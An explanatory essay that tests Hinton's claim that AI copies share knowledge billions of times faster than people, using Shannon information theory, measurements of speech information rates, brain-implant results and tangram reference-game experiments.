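# Why bits per second overstates or understates differences in knowledge-sharing capacity

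## The claim that machines share knowledge billions of times faster, and what a bit measures

People share knowledge mostly through speech and writing, and speech carries somewhere between ten and a few tens of bits per second. (A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.) Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consist of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Together the weights determine how the network behaves, and the network learns by changing them. Because the weights are numbers in a file, one copy of a network can share what it has learned by sending its weights, or changes to them, to another copy as fast as the hardware allows, which may be billions or trillions of bits per second.

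Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, uses this difference to argue that digital intelligence is superior to biological intelligence. On the podcast *The Diary Of A CEO* in June 2025, according to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that a sentence carries maybe 100 bits and that people in conversation transfer about 10 bits a second, if they're lucky. He said that copies of a model transfer trillions of bits a second and so are "billions of times better than us at sharing information".

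The mechanism he has in mind is simple enough to write down. Several copies of a network start with identical weights on separate machines, and each reads a different part of the internet. Each copy computes, for every weight, the small change that would fit the network better to what that copy has just read; in Hinton's example, one connection goes from 2.4 "votes" to 2.5. The copies then send each other these changes, and all of them apply the average:

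new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Here Δ₁ is the full list of changes from the first copy and Δ₂ the list from the second. If the first copy's change to a weight is +0.1 and the second copy's is zero, both copies raise that weight by 0.05. The copies are then identical again, so they can repeat the procedure, and each has learned from data it never saw. People cannot do this because brains differ in their wiring and in how their neurons respond. Even a complete list of one person's connection strengths would be no use to anyone else. A pupil has to learn by imitating what the teacher says and does. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk by Hinton, calls this process "slow and painful".

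Hinton's figures vary. A trillion bits a second is a hundred billion times ten bits a second, so "billions" is modest by his own figures. Two weeks before the podcast, he gave a public lecture in Bristol, and the abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page describes the copies as only "millions of times more efficient than us". In a 2026 conversation with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he gave an amount instead of a speed, saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits", or about one bit per connection. These differences matter little, because he is giving orders of magnitude to a general audience. His argument would hold even if the ratio were a thousand times smaller, so the factor of four between his ten bits a second and the 39 or so that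 linguists have measured doesn't affect it.

*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (roughly, "Do AI replicas really learn and share instantly?"), a Korean critique in OhmyNews, raises the more serious objection that chatbots do not learn from conversations as they happen. Training takes place mostly before a new version comes out, and what looks like learning between versions is usually the system feeding stored text from earlier exchanges to a model whose weights have not changed. This is a fair correction to Hinton's picture of 10,000 minds that all know a thing the moment one of them learns it. But his mechanism still applies during training, when developers routinely split the data among many machines and average the resulting changes.

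The same article describes a case in which data on one server call for lowering a weight and data on another call for raising it. Averaging handles this easily, since +0.1 and −0.1 average to zero. But the weight then stays where it was, even though the machines have sent exactly as many bits as they would have if they had agreed completely.

The channel rate, the number of bits sent divided by the time taken, is perhaps a hundred billion times higher for links between machines than for speech. Concluding that machines share a hundred billion times as much knowledge per second requires a premise that Hinton does not state, that a bit sent between machines brings the receiving machine about as much knowledge as a bit of speech brings a listener. If a bit of speech brings a thousand times more, the machines' advantage shrinks a thousandfold. A bit of speech could also bring less, which would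 make the advantage larger.

### What a bit counts

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, developed the modern measure of information. His paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treats a message as one selection from a set of possible messages. Selecting one of M equally likely messages gives log₂ M bits. A relay with two positions can store one bit, and three relays, which have eight joint positions, can store three. A teletype machine with 32 symbols sends five bits with every symbol, so at n symbols per second its channel has a capacity of 5n bits per second. Shannon noted that this is a maximum, and that the source feeding the channel determines whether the actual rate reaches it. An operator who only ever sends the letter A uses the channel at full speed but conveys no information. By this measure, Hinton's 100-bit sentence is a selection from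 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, equally likely sentences.

A measurement in bits does not depend on what the messages mean. "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem," Shannon wrote, because engineers have to build a telephone system before anyone knows what the callers will say. The system must therefore work for every message they might select.

Readers of the 1948 paper could easily overlook how narrow this made the theory. Warren Weaver, a science administrator at the Rockefeller Foundation, spelled it out in the essay that opens the book edition, Shannon and Weaver (1949), *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He distinguished three levels of problem. Level A is technical and concerns how accurately the symbols arrive. Level B concerns how precisely those symbols convey what the sender meant. Level C concerns whether the meaning changes what the receiver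 does in the way the sender wanted. Shannon's theory belongs primarily to level A. In Weaver's example, there are two possible messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". The sender signals the first with a 0 and the second with a 1, so one bit selects the entire Bible.

Weaver concluded that level A matters beyond engineering, because levels B and C can use only the symbols that got through, so any limit at level A also limits them. This is the best support that information theory offers Hinton. A listener who has received n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ messages, however clever the listener is, and for speech n grows slowly. But a limit on the number of distinguishable messages doesn't limit how much each one conveys, as the Bible example shows. Hinton's figures describe level A, and from them he draws a conclusion about level C, that each copy benefits from the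 experience of all the others.

Possible messages are seldom equally likely, and the measure has to allow for that. Entropy is the least average number of bits needed to identify a message X when its probabilities p(x) are known:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Shannon's paper gives the example of a source that prints the letters A to E. When all five are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits per letter. When their probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, it drops to 2.12, because a sensible code gives shorter signals to more common letters, as telegraphers did when they gave E a single dot.

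The saving goes only to those who have the probabilities right. Someone who codes the second source as though all five letters were equally common still pays 2.32 bits. That figure is the cross-entropy, the average cost when the true probabilities are P and the code rests on a model Q:

H(P, Q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed per letter because the model is wrong, here 0.20. It is never negative, so a wrong model cannot reduce the average number of bits, and it becomes infinite if the model gives probability zero to something that does occur. Weaver remarked that after "in the event" an English speaker expects "that" and hardly expects "elephant". If a reader gives "that" a probability of one half and "elephant" one chance in a million, the first word carries one bit for that reader and the second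 about twenty.

Expectations, then, are part of the bill, and so is anything else that the receiver already has. Conditional information is the average number of bits that a receiver who holds Y still needs in order to recover X:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x|y)

The conditional entropy H(X|Y) equals the full entropy H(X) if Y is independent of X, and zero if Y completely determines X. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(x|y), is a similar measure for a single object and doesn't require probabilities. It is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. The length of any program that does this is an upper bound on K(x|y), but no general procedure can calculate the exact value.

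### One recipe, three messages

Two cooks own the same book of 1,024 recipes. One of them wants the other to make a particular dish tonight, and any recipe is as likely as any other. A page number is enough, and it costs 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. (Telegraph companies sold something very like this. Shannon mentions the standard greeting telegrams of his day, in which a short run of numbers stood for a sentence or two.)

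A second cook does not own the book and needs the full text of the recipe, which is 2,000 characters long. If sender and receiver share a model of English good enough to code each character in about one bit, the text takes about 2,000 bits. If they know only that it uses 26 letters and a space, and not which letters are common, each character takes 4.75 bits and the recipe about 9,500. An ordinary text file uses eight bits per character, or 16,000 for the recipe.

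A third cook, also without the book, gets a one-megabyte scan of the page. That is 8 million bits.

All three cooks can now serve the same dish, though the third received 800,000 times as many bits as the first. A person who cannot read learns nothing from any of the three messages.

| Receiver | Message | Payload | Conditional information | Knowledge gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the book | Page number | 10 bits | 10 bits | Can serve the dish |
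| No book | Compressed text | 2,000 bits | About 2,000 bits | Can serve the dish |
| No book | Scan | 8,000,000 bits | About 2,000 bits | Can serve the dish |
| Owns the book | Scan | 8,000,000 bits | 10 bits | Can serve the dish |
| Cannot read | Any of the three | 10 to 8,000,000 bits | 2,000 bits or more | None |

The payload is the number of bits physically sent. It is a property of the message, and anyone can read it off the file. The conditional information in the table is what the receiver still needed to complete the recipe, so it varies between receivers even when the file is the same. It also depends on what one wants to recover, which here is the recipe. If the goal were to recover the scan pixel for pixel, the conditional information would also include the grain of the paper and the tilt of the camera. Those details would be new to every cook in the example, so Shannon's measure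 would include them even though they are noise that no cook could use.

Knowledge gained is what the receiver can answer or do after the message that it could not before, and the only way to measure it is to test the receiver. The other two counts cannot replace that test, as the example of a person who cannot read shows. Given a written recipe, this person could copy every letter onto a card without a mistake, so the message has arrived in full at level A, but they still could not use it to cook dinner.

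How the two cooks compare depends on the test. The cook with the book could already make all 1,024 dishes and needed only to know which one to make. By guessing, she would have been right one time in 1,024, and with the page number she is right every time. The cook who received the text has learned a dish she can make again next year. The two are equal if the test is whether each can serve what was ordered tonight. But if we count the dishes each can make that she could not make yesterday, the first cook scores zero and the second scores one.

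The 10 bits were enough only because the cook already had the book. It holds about two million bits of text, at the same rate of one bit per character, and she received those the day she bought it. That text is part of the shared prior, which is whatever the sender and receiver both know or expect before the message is sent. The sender also has to know that she owns the book, and which edition. If her edition has different page numbers, she will receive all 10 bits correctly and still cook the wrong dish.

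### The same counts for language models

Hinton's ratio divides a payload, the trillion bits per second that machines transmit, by something closer to conditional information. His figure of ten bits per second for speech estimates what a listener who already knows the language still has to be told. The payload of speech is much larger, since an ordinary digital telephone line carries a voice at 64,000 bits per second. If both sides are measured by payload, the machine rate is about 16 million times the rate of speech, compared with the hundred billion that Hinton's figures give.

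Counting conditional information on both sides instead requires knowing what language models have available to send. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Training consists largely of adjusting the model's weights to lower the cross-entropy between these predictions and real text. The weights then stay fixed while the model is in use, but the hidden state changes from one text to the next. The hidden state is the list of numbers that the model computes internally for each token in order to make its prediction.

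The payloads differ enormously in size. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes 65,536 bits. A trillion weights at the same precision take 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes. These sizes depend only on the format and would be the same if every number were random.

In one round of Hinton's averaging with a model of that size, a copy that has read 1,000 pages of 2,000 characters each sends its changes to all the weights, a payload of 16 trillion bits. The receiving copy has the same old weights and training program, so it could have computed those changes itself from the pages, which take only about two million bits at one bit per character. Those bits, plus the few needed to specify the order of the pages and any random choices in the program, are an upper bound on the conditional information, about eight million times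 smaller than the payload. If the receiving copy has already read the same pages in the same order, the conditional information is zero, though the payload is still 16 trillion bits. OhmyNews correctly points out that machines running in parallel do not always reproduce a calculation to the last digit, but those last digits add bits without adding knowledge.

Sending the pages instead, however, would require the receiving copy to repeat the training computation. If a thousand copies each train on their own thousand pages, averaging gives every copy the combined result of a million pages, although each has processed only a thousand. This saving is an advantage over human pupils, who must each do their own studying, and neither the payload nor the conditional information measures it.

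## Human speech: what 39 bits per second counts

The figure of 39 bits per second comes mainly from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), in which Coupé, Oh and colleagues compared 17 languages from Europe and Asia. For each language, they multiplied the number of syllables people speak per second by the number of bits per syllable.

To measure speaking rate, the researchers recorded 170 adults reading 15 short texts aloud in their native languages. The texts were translations of one another, which kept the content roughly the same. Participants read each text silently once and aloud at least twice, and the researchers analysed the second or third reading aloud. They cut every pause longer than 150 milliseconds and counted syllables as a dictionary gives them, so "probably" has three even when the speaker drops the middle one. The average was 6.63 syllables per second,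 with individual speakers ranging from about 4.3 to 9.1.

The researchers calculated the bits per syllable from large collections of written text in each language. They counted how often each syllable follows another and computed the conditional entropy of a syllable given the one before it in the same word. For the first syllable of a word, they used a start-of-word marker as the preceding syllable. Basque has the lowest value, 4.8 bits, equivalent to a choice among 28 equally likely syllables. Vietnamese has the highest, 8.0 bits, or a choice among 256.

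The product of the two numbers averages 39.15 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5.10. Speakers of languages with low-information syllables tend to talk faster. To convey 39 bits in a second, a Basque speaker needs about eight syllables and a Vietnamese speaker about five. Coupé and colleagues were interested in this trade-off, which they suspect reflects a limit on how fast human brains process language. A comparison with machines, however, requires the figure of 39 itself, which depends on how well one assumes the listener can predict what comes next.

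Coupé and colleagues' calculation uses little context. It predicts each syllable from only the one before it and starts afresh with every word. Weaver's English speaker hears "in the event" and expects "that", but the calculation assigns "that" the same number of bits after any word. Coupé and colleagues knew this, but they could not use longer contexts for every language because some of their text collections listed only words and their frequencies, with no sentences. They left longer contexts to later work.

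Trott's review of the study, *Do different languages really convey information at the same rate?*, raises a different objection. The calculation measures uncertainty about which syllable comes next, not uncertainty about what the speaker means. Trott also points out that languages with more possible syllables tend to have a higher conditional entropy, so the trade-off might only be between talking speed and the size of the syllable inventory.

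Coupé and colleagues partly answer the complaint about meaning. Their texts are translations, so the number of syllables a language needs for a text shows how much of the content each syllable carries. Across the 17 languages, this amount correlates closely with bits per syllable (0.91), so syllables with more bits do convey more of the content. But the correlation only compares languages with each other. It would be just as high if every figure in bits were doubled, so it cannot confirm that a second of speech carries 39 bits of meaning rather than 20 or 80.

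### The same speech for a better-informed listener

Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, used language models that can take much more than one syllable into account. He trained them on transcripts of 960 hours of English audiobooks and tested them on another 5.4 hours by 40 speakers. The rate is

bits per second = −(1/D) Σ log₂ q(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the model gave to each unit w that actually came next, and D is the length of the recording in seconds. This is cross-entropy again, per second instead of per unit. The units can be phones (single speech sounds), syllables, words or common phrases. "The staircase groaned" is 14 phones, four syllables or three words.

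With a perfect model, the choice of unit would not affect the bit rate. If "York" were the only word that ever followed "New", it would have a probability of one there and add zero bits, so treating "New York" as a single unit would not lower the rate. Real models are imperfect, so the unit matters a little. Kamper got his lowest rate for spoken sounds, 28.07 bits per second, by using words as the units in a small transformer (the type of network behind current chatbots) with about 20 million weights. The rate was 29.56 with single phones and 29.27 with a vocabulary of words plus 5,000 longer combinations.

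Earlier studies gave 50 bits per second for phones and 39 for syllables. Kamper warns against comparing these figures directly because the studies defined the rate differently and used different data. Differences in speaking pace alone could account for the gap between 39 and 28. His 960 hours of audiobooks contain 13 million syllables, or 3.8 per second, whereas Coupé and colleagues counted 6.63 per second after removing pauses. At their average of about 5.9 bits per syllable, the audiobooks would carry about 22 bits per second, which is lower than any rate Kamper measured.

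It is safer to compare his own results with each other, since the speech stays the same and only the predictor changes.

| What predicts the speech | Form of the speech | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but a list of the 39 phones | Sounds | About 51 |
| The two preceding words | Sounds | 31.05 |
| Small transformer | Sounds | 28.07 |
| Small transformer | Spelled text | 27.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Spelled text | 25.90 |
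| Qwen2.5-3B | Spelled text | 25.26 |

The top row is calculated from Kamper's counts for the training recordings. The readers produce 9.7 phones per second, and a choice among 39 equally likely phones takes 5.3 bits. The other rows are his measurements. The rows for sounds and for spelled text form separate series because spelling distinguishes words that sound the same, such as "two" and "too". The Qwen models have 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, and their developers trained them on about 18 trillion tokens of text.

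In both series the rate falls as the predictor improves, although the readers did not slow down or leave anything out. A lower rate can therefore mean that the listener knows more. Someone who knows the sounds of English but none of its words needs about 51 bits per second to write down what they hear, but understands none of it. A listener who predicts English as well as the larger Qwen model does needs half as many bits and may follow the whole story.

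Oddly, Hinton's ratio doubles when the only change is that the person has learned English. Dividing his trillion bits per second by 51 gives machines an advantage of about 20 billion times over people in sharing information, while dividing by 25 gives them an advantage of 40 billion times.

The rate can also fall because the listener already knows the content. Someone who knows the book by heart needs almost no bits to recover the reading, and learns almost nothing from it. This may explain some of the Qwen models' lead, since Kamper's recordings come from public-domain books, and 18 trillion tokens of training text could easily include a few of them. We can't tell from a low bit rate alone whether a listener is following every word of a new story or hearing it for the tenth time.

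Human listeners base their predictions on far less language than Qwen does. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Xie and Alanwar estimate that a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20. Qwen's training text is tens of thousands of times larger than even the upper figure. But people also see what the speaker is looking at, remember yesterday's conversation and know something of the speaker's habits, none of which is in an audiobook transcript.

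Kamper gives a caveat similar to Trott's. He measured the information rate of a sequence of sounds, not of the message a speaker wants to convey, which he considers far harder to measure. The message can contain more or less information than the sounds. In his main experiments "two" and "too" are the same unit, so the model assigns no bits to the choice between them, though a listener still has to work out which one the speaker meant. Xie and Alanwar note that the 39 bits per second also leave out intonation, emotion and the speaker's identity. A sarcastic "great" therefore counts for as many bits as a sincere one, and a listener who misses the sarcasm receives every counted bit correctly but believes the opposite of what the speaker meant.

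### Ten bits per second for everything people do

Hinton's rounder figure of ten bits per second matches a broader claim by Zheng and Meister (2024). In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they argue that people perceive, act and think at about 10 bits per second, while their senses gather about a billion. They relied entirely on existing measurements from laboratories, video games and memory contests, and converted each into bits.

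Their leading example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

To explain the result, Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in any second, or roughly 2¹⁰. The calculation ignores how hard the typist hits the keys, treating this variation as noise that makes no difference to the task.

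The last factor, bits per character, matters most. If all letters were equally likely, each character would carry 4.75 bits, and the same typing speed would amount to almost 48 bits per second. Zheng and Meister use one bit because English is so predictable, and they point out that typists depend on this predictability, since they slow down sharply when copying random characters. That is a good argument, and it also means that the ten-bit figure applies to a person who knows English, just as Kamper's 25 bits apply to a model that does.

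Memory contests avoid the problem. In the "Speed Cards" event, a contestant looks through a shuffled deck and has to give the exact order after a delay. There are 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶, so each order carries about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. A shuffled deck has no pattern to exploit, so background knowledge doesn't reduce the information a contestant has to memorise. Speed Cards is therefore better evidence than typing for a limit on how fast people take in information. The record for binary digits, 1,467 memorised in five minutes, gives only 4.9 bits per second.

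The "ten" is thus a round number for a range, which in Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 bits per second to 50 (for recognising objects). The list includes speech twice. The figure for speaking, 39, comes from Coupé and colleagues. The figure for listening, 13, assumes 160 words per minute, a recommended speed for presentations, and one bit per character, as for typing. Because the two figures rely on different predictors and speaking rates, they don't show that speakers send three times as much as listeners receive.

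Kamper's audiobooks help separate these causes, because the readers in his training set average 163 words per minute, almost the same speed that Zheng and Meister assume for listening. At that speed, Qwen2.5-3B still needed 25 bits per second. People may predict English about twice as well as this model does. Someone listening to a novel has the advantage of knowing the preceding chapters, whereas Kamper gave the model a sample of similar text before each utterance. Alternatively, one bit per character may be too low for this kind of prose, and Kamper's results don't show which explanation is right.

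### The billion bits and the critics

Zheng and Meister divide the billion bits per second by the 10 bits per second and get 100 million, which they call the sifting number and describe as possibly the largest unexplained number in brain science. The billion comes from the eye, where one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the retina, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and six million cones together can transmit 1.6 billion.

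The two sides of this ratio measure different things, as do the two sides of Hinton's. The billion is a capacity, the most that the cones could transmit, and neighbouring cones often receive nearly the same light. The ten is closer to conditional information. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second, because circuits in the retina compress the signal at least tenfold before it leaves the eye. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate of about ten million, which other researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. With that figure, the sifting number falls from 100 million to one million. That is still an enormous reduction that needs explaining, but a good part of the original number was repetition that the eye removes.

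Other critics think ten bits per second is too low. The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, in a published Comment summarised by Xie and Alanwar, accept that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but object that it doesn't hold for the unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei had already made this point to The New York Times (2024) when the original paper came out. He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, but said that if you include the signals that keep a person upright or help them recover when they trip, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate".

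It is hard to say how much higher the rate is. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* offers a rough calculation for posture. Recording 14 groups of joints ten times a second, with ten possible positions for each group, takes about 465 bits per second. But this treats each position as independent of the last, and an elbow that is bent now will be bent in much the same way a tenth of a second later. The real figure must be lower, and how much lower again depends on how well the next posture can be predicted from the last.

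Zheng and Meister had considered unconscious processing, with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adjusted to seeing edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Even if the adjustment was perfect, it amounts to log₂(180/40), or about two bits, over the whole period. But this argument concerns slow learning, so it doesn't address Sauerbrei's example of someone who trips and recovers within a second.

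Meister has also replied to the general objection, though not specifically to the Comment. In *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, an article for Caltech's magazine, Neith reports that Meister thinks much faster unconscious processing is possible in principle but has seen no evidence for it. Meister would like to see someone demonstrably learn or respond much faster than ten bits per second allows. His colleague Colin Camerer, a behavioural economist, suspects that the available experiments may be too simple to reveal what people can do, and wants researchers to study experts performing much more complicated tasks.

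The dispute about movement matters less for sharing knowledge than it seems to. Keeping one's balance may well involve thousands of bits per second, but nobody can pass those bits on by talking, which is why a child has to learn to ride a bicycle by practicing. Critics and defenders agree on a rate of some tens of bits per second or less for conscious tasks, which include explaining something to another person.

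### Would a brain implant raise the rate?

If the mouth or hand limits how fast people communicate, a brain implant should help. Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes such implants, has argued this for years. In a 2018 interview that Zheng and Meister quote, he said that people have "a bandwidth problem" and that communicating through one's fingers is too slow. He argued that an implant with a high data rate would let people keep up with AI.

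Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". They argue that people feel they have far more going on in their heads than they can express because they could think or do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and they easily mistake this for doing all of them at once. They predict that Musk's brain will communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and say he could just as well use a telephone.

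The best evidence in "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" that the brain, rather than the hands or mouth, limits human output comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A solver studies the cube, then puts on the blindfold and turns it from memory. In one record of 12.78 seconds, the studying took about 5.5. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the solver took in 11.8 bits per second while the hands had little to do. Solvers divide their time about equally between studying and turning. If the fingers were the bottleneck, one would expect the studying to take much less time than the turning.

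Zheng and Meister cite two implant results. In 2021, researchers decoded a paralysed patient's attempted handwriting at 90 characters per minute, which is 1.5 bits per second at one bit per character. In 2023, attempted speech was decoded at up to 62 words per minute, or about 5 bits per second by the same conversion. Both are slower than the typist at 10 bits per second. In pointing tasks, an ordinary hand-held mouse reaches roughly 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second, while the Brainfingers interface, which requires no surgery, reaches less than 0.5, according to *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*.

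These rates don't show whether Musk or his critics are right. For a patient who can neither speak nor type, the channel is the bottleneck, as Musk describes. Switching from handwriting to speech more than tripled the rate, presumably without a matching increase in how fast anyone thought. But Musk's larger claim concerns healthy people. An implant would support that claim only if it carried what its user wants to say at a rate clearly above that of unaided speech. Rates of 1.5 and 5 bits per second are too low to test this.

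Counting the electrodes or measuring the data they produce would not test it either. Angle, who heads the implant maker Paradromics and so has a commercial interest in the question, compares an implant to a speed camera. The camera needs a high-resolution picture to read a number plate, but the billing office needs only eight bits for each character. Similarly, an implant may have to record a great deal of brain activity to recover one slow decision. Angle accepts the low rate of human behaviour and agrees that it undercuts the idea that people are held back by their bodies. Angle argues for faster implants on the grounds of experience and control instead, because a paralysed person may want to see a face again or move an arm, and a spoken description or a robot that does everything by itself is a poor substitute.

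Zheng and Meister would give most such patients a microphone, since the great majority can still speak. Their example of a command to a robotic exoskeleton is "Siri: sip beer", which is enough if the robot can already find the glass, lift it without spilling and bring it to the patient's mouth.

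## Picture-matching experiments: how partners learn to say more with fewer words

A command as short as "sip beer" works only because the robot can already do everything the command leaves out. When people talk, the speaker also has to find out what the listener can fill in. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied how eight pairs of Stanford students did this. The students in each pair sat with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, black figures made of seven simple shapes. Some of the figures look vaguely like people. One student, the director, had the cards in a fixed order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. They went through the positions in sequence and could talk as much as they liked. Then both got the same figures in new random orders and started again. Six rounds took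 about 25 minutes.

Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and the error rate over the whole experiment was only 2%. One director introduced a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". The description became "the person ice skating that has two arms" in the second round and "the ice skater" by the sixth.

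The full sentence from the first round has 20 words and about 110 characters. An ordinary text file stores it in roughly 870 bits and the last description in about 120. A listener who knows English but not the game needs fewer bits. Xie and Alanwar give reading rates of 28 to 45 bits per second and 238 words per minute, which works out to 7 to 11 bits per word. At ten bits per word, the description shrinks from about 200 bits to 30, about a seventh as many, and the average description shrinks from about 410 to 80. The matcher still picks the same card, and picking one of 12 figures takes at most log₂ 12, or 3.6 bits, in either round. But the matcher also learned from the first sentence to see a skater in the figure, and the later descriptions depend on that.

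Within each round, the number of cards left to place falls from 12 to one, so the matcher needs fewer bits for each successive card and none for the last. Directors' descriptions shortened by 4.6 words per position in the first round but by only 0.4 in the sixth. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that information theory alone can't explain this difference, since the choice narrows equally in every round. Some of it must arise because later descriptions, such as "the ice skater", are already so short that there is little to cut. They propose that pairs come to rely on a description they have both accepted, which then depends less on the other cards on the table.

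Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, repeated the experiment with 83 pairs who typed to each other online. After each choice, the director saw which figure the matcher had clicked. Descriptions shortened more if the matcher had chosen correctly the last time that figure came up, but a correct choice had no such effect on the description of the next, different figure. Practice at describing therefore can't account for all of the shortening, and the director also needs evidence that the particular description worked.

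Directors dropped whole phrases at a time and kept nouns more often than words like "the" and "and". They were also more likely to keep a word they had used for only one figure in the first round than a word they had used for several. Different pairs settled on different labels for the same figure, so a label that is clear to one pair may mean little to another.

### When the partner changes

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, had directors play six rounds with one matcher and then six more with a second, using the same figures. In one version, the second matcher spent the first game in another room on an unrelated task. These are the directors' words per figure:

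| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First matcher | 40.7 | 19.1 | 13.1 | 11.0 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Second matcher | 30.4 | 18.1 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 6.7 |

After switching to a new matcher, the directors knew the figures just as well as before, but their descriptions went from about 8 words back to 30. Their experience shortened their descriptions by about ten words per figure in the first round with the new matcher and by almost nothing after that.

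In the same groups, the channel rate reflected little of the pairs' improvement. With the first matcher, the 12 placements took 304 seconds in round one and 48 in round six, so the pairs became about six times faster, going from about 2.4 figures per minute to 15. The director's speech rose by only about a quarter, from about 1.6 words per second to 2, or from 16 to 20 bits per second at ten bits per word.

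In other versions, the second matcher could follow the first game. A matcher who had sat silently at the director's table needed 15.4 words per figure in the first round of the second game. One who had watched the cards and heard everything over a video link needed 22.6, although both had received the same information and the director knew it. The gap is clearer in the time they took, which was 70 seconds for the first and 128 for the second. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark conclude that speakers rely more confidently on what they share with someone who took part in the conversation, even silently. A matcher who had heard every word from across the room without seeing the cards needed 45.5 words per figure, more than the one who had heard nothing of the first game.

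Some of what speakers learn with one partner carries over to new partners and new figures. In *From partners to populations* (2021), participants' descriptions grew longer at each change of partner, but their first description for each new partner was shorter than their first for the previous one. One would expect this if speakers use each partner as evidence about what people in general will understand. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), participants described 20 tangrams alone, played a matching game with a partner using ten others, and then described the original 20 to that partner. The paper reports that the conventions formed in the game generalized to the tangrams that weren't in it.

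### Partners with different expectations

A director with a new matcher doesn't know exactly what the matcher expects. Shannon's theory in its usual form leaves this problem out, because sender and receiver use the same probabilities. With a common prior, a speaker could number her possible thoughts from most to least likely and say only the number. But if the listener ranks them slightly differently, he may misinterpret every message. The Kullback–Leibler penalty doesn't solve this either, because it assumes that the sender knows exactly which wrong model the receiver is using.

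Juba, Kalai and colleagues, in *Compression without a common prior* (2011), calculated what it costs to communicate without this knowledge. The speaker gives each message m a probability p(m), and the listener gives it q(m). The speaker knows only that the two never differ by more than a factor α:

p(m)/α ≤ q(m) ≤ α p(m)

If α is 1, they have identical expectations. A writer can choose a small α for close colleagues but needs a larger one for readers from several disciplines.

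Speaker and listener also share a dictionary, which gives every message a random string of one bit, another of two bits, and so on. Many messages have the same short string, so short strings are ambiguous. The listener chooses whichever possible meaning he finds most likely. The speaker therefore sends the shortest string for which her intended message is, by her own estimate, more than α² times as likely as any other meaning. She needs α² because the listener may consider the right meaning α times less likely than she does and a wrong one α times more likely. The average length of a message is then at most

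H(p) + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits

H(p) is the entropy, roughly the number of bits the message would need if the speaker and listener shared a prior. The second term is the number of extra bits needed because the speaker doesn't know the listener's expectations. Fewer than α²/p(m) other messages are likely enough to be confused with message m, so its string needs about log₂(α²/p(m)) bits to differ from theirs. Averaging this over all messages gives the first two terms. The final 2 bits allow for rounding up and for cases in which two messages happen to have the same string.

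The number of extra bits needed grows slowly as expectations diverge. Expectations that differ by a factor of two require 2 extra bits, and expectations that differ by a factor of a thousand require about 20, or two words at ten bits per word. This makes redundancy reasonable, since a couple of extra words can make a message clear to listeners who expect very different things. Juba and colleagues also showed that when expectations differ by a factor of α, some distributions require at least log₂ α extra bits. In *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, Braverman and Juba (2018) later proved lower bounds that are tight up to logarithmically smaller terms, so a better scheme could save few bits.

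Ambiguity is reasonable because it allows shorter messages. If every string had only one meaning regardless of context, then with a million possible messages, at least one would need about 19 bits on average, even if both sides were already certain it was coming. An ambiguous code can give that message a short string and rely on context to make the meaning clear. For example, "Alice said that Bob lied to Eve" has at least two readings, but a listener who knows the story rarely needs a longer sentence.

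The theory covers one-way messages, and Juba and colleagues say it is unrealistic in several ways, such as treating all misunderstandings as equally bad. They also suggest a version for computers and printers that tries a small α first and a larger one if the message fails. The students in the tangram game did much the same. When one director said "the rabbit" and the matcher answered with a doubtful "uh", the director added that it was asleep, with ears and a head pointing down.

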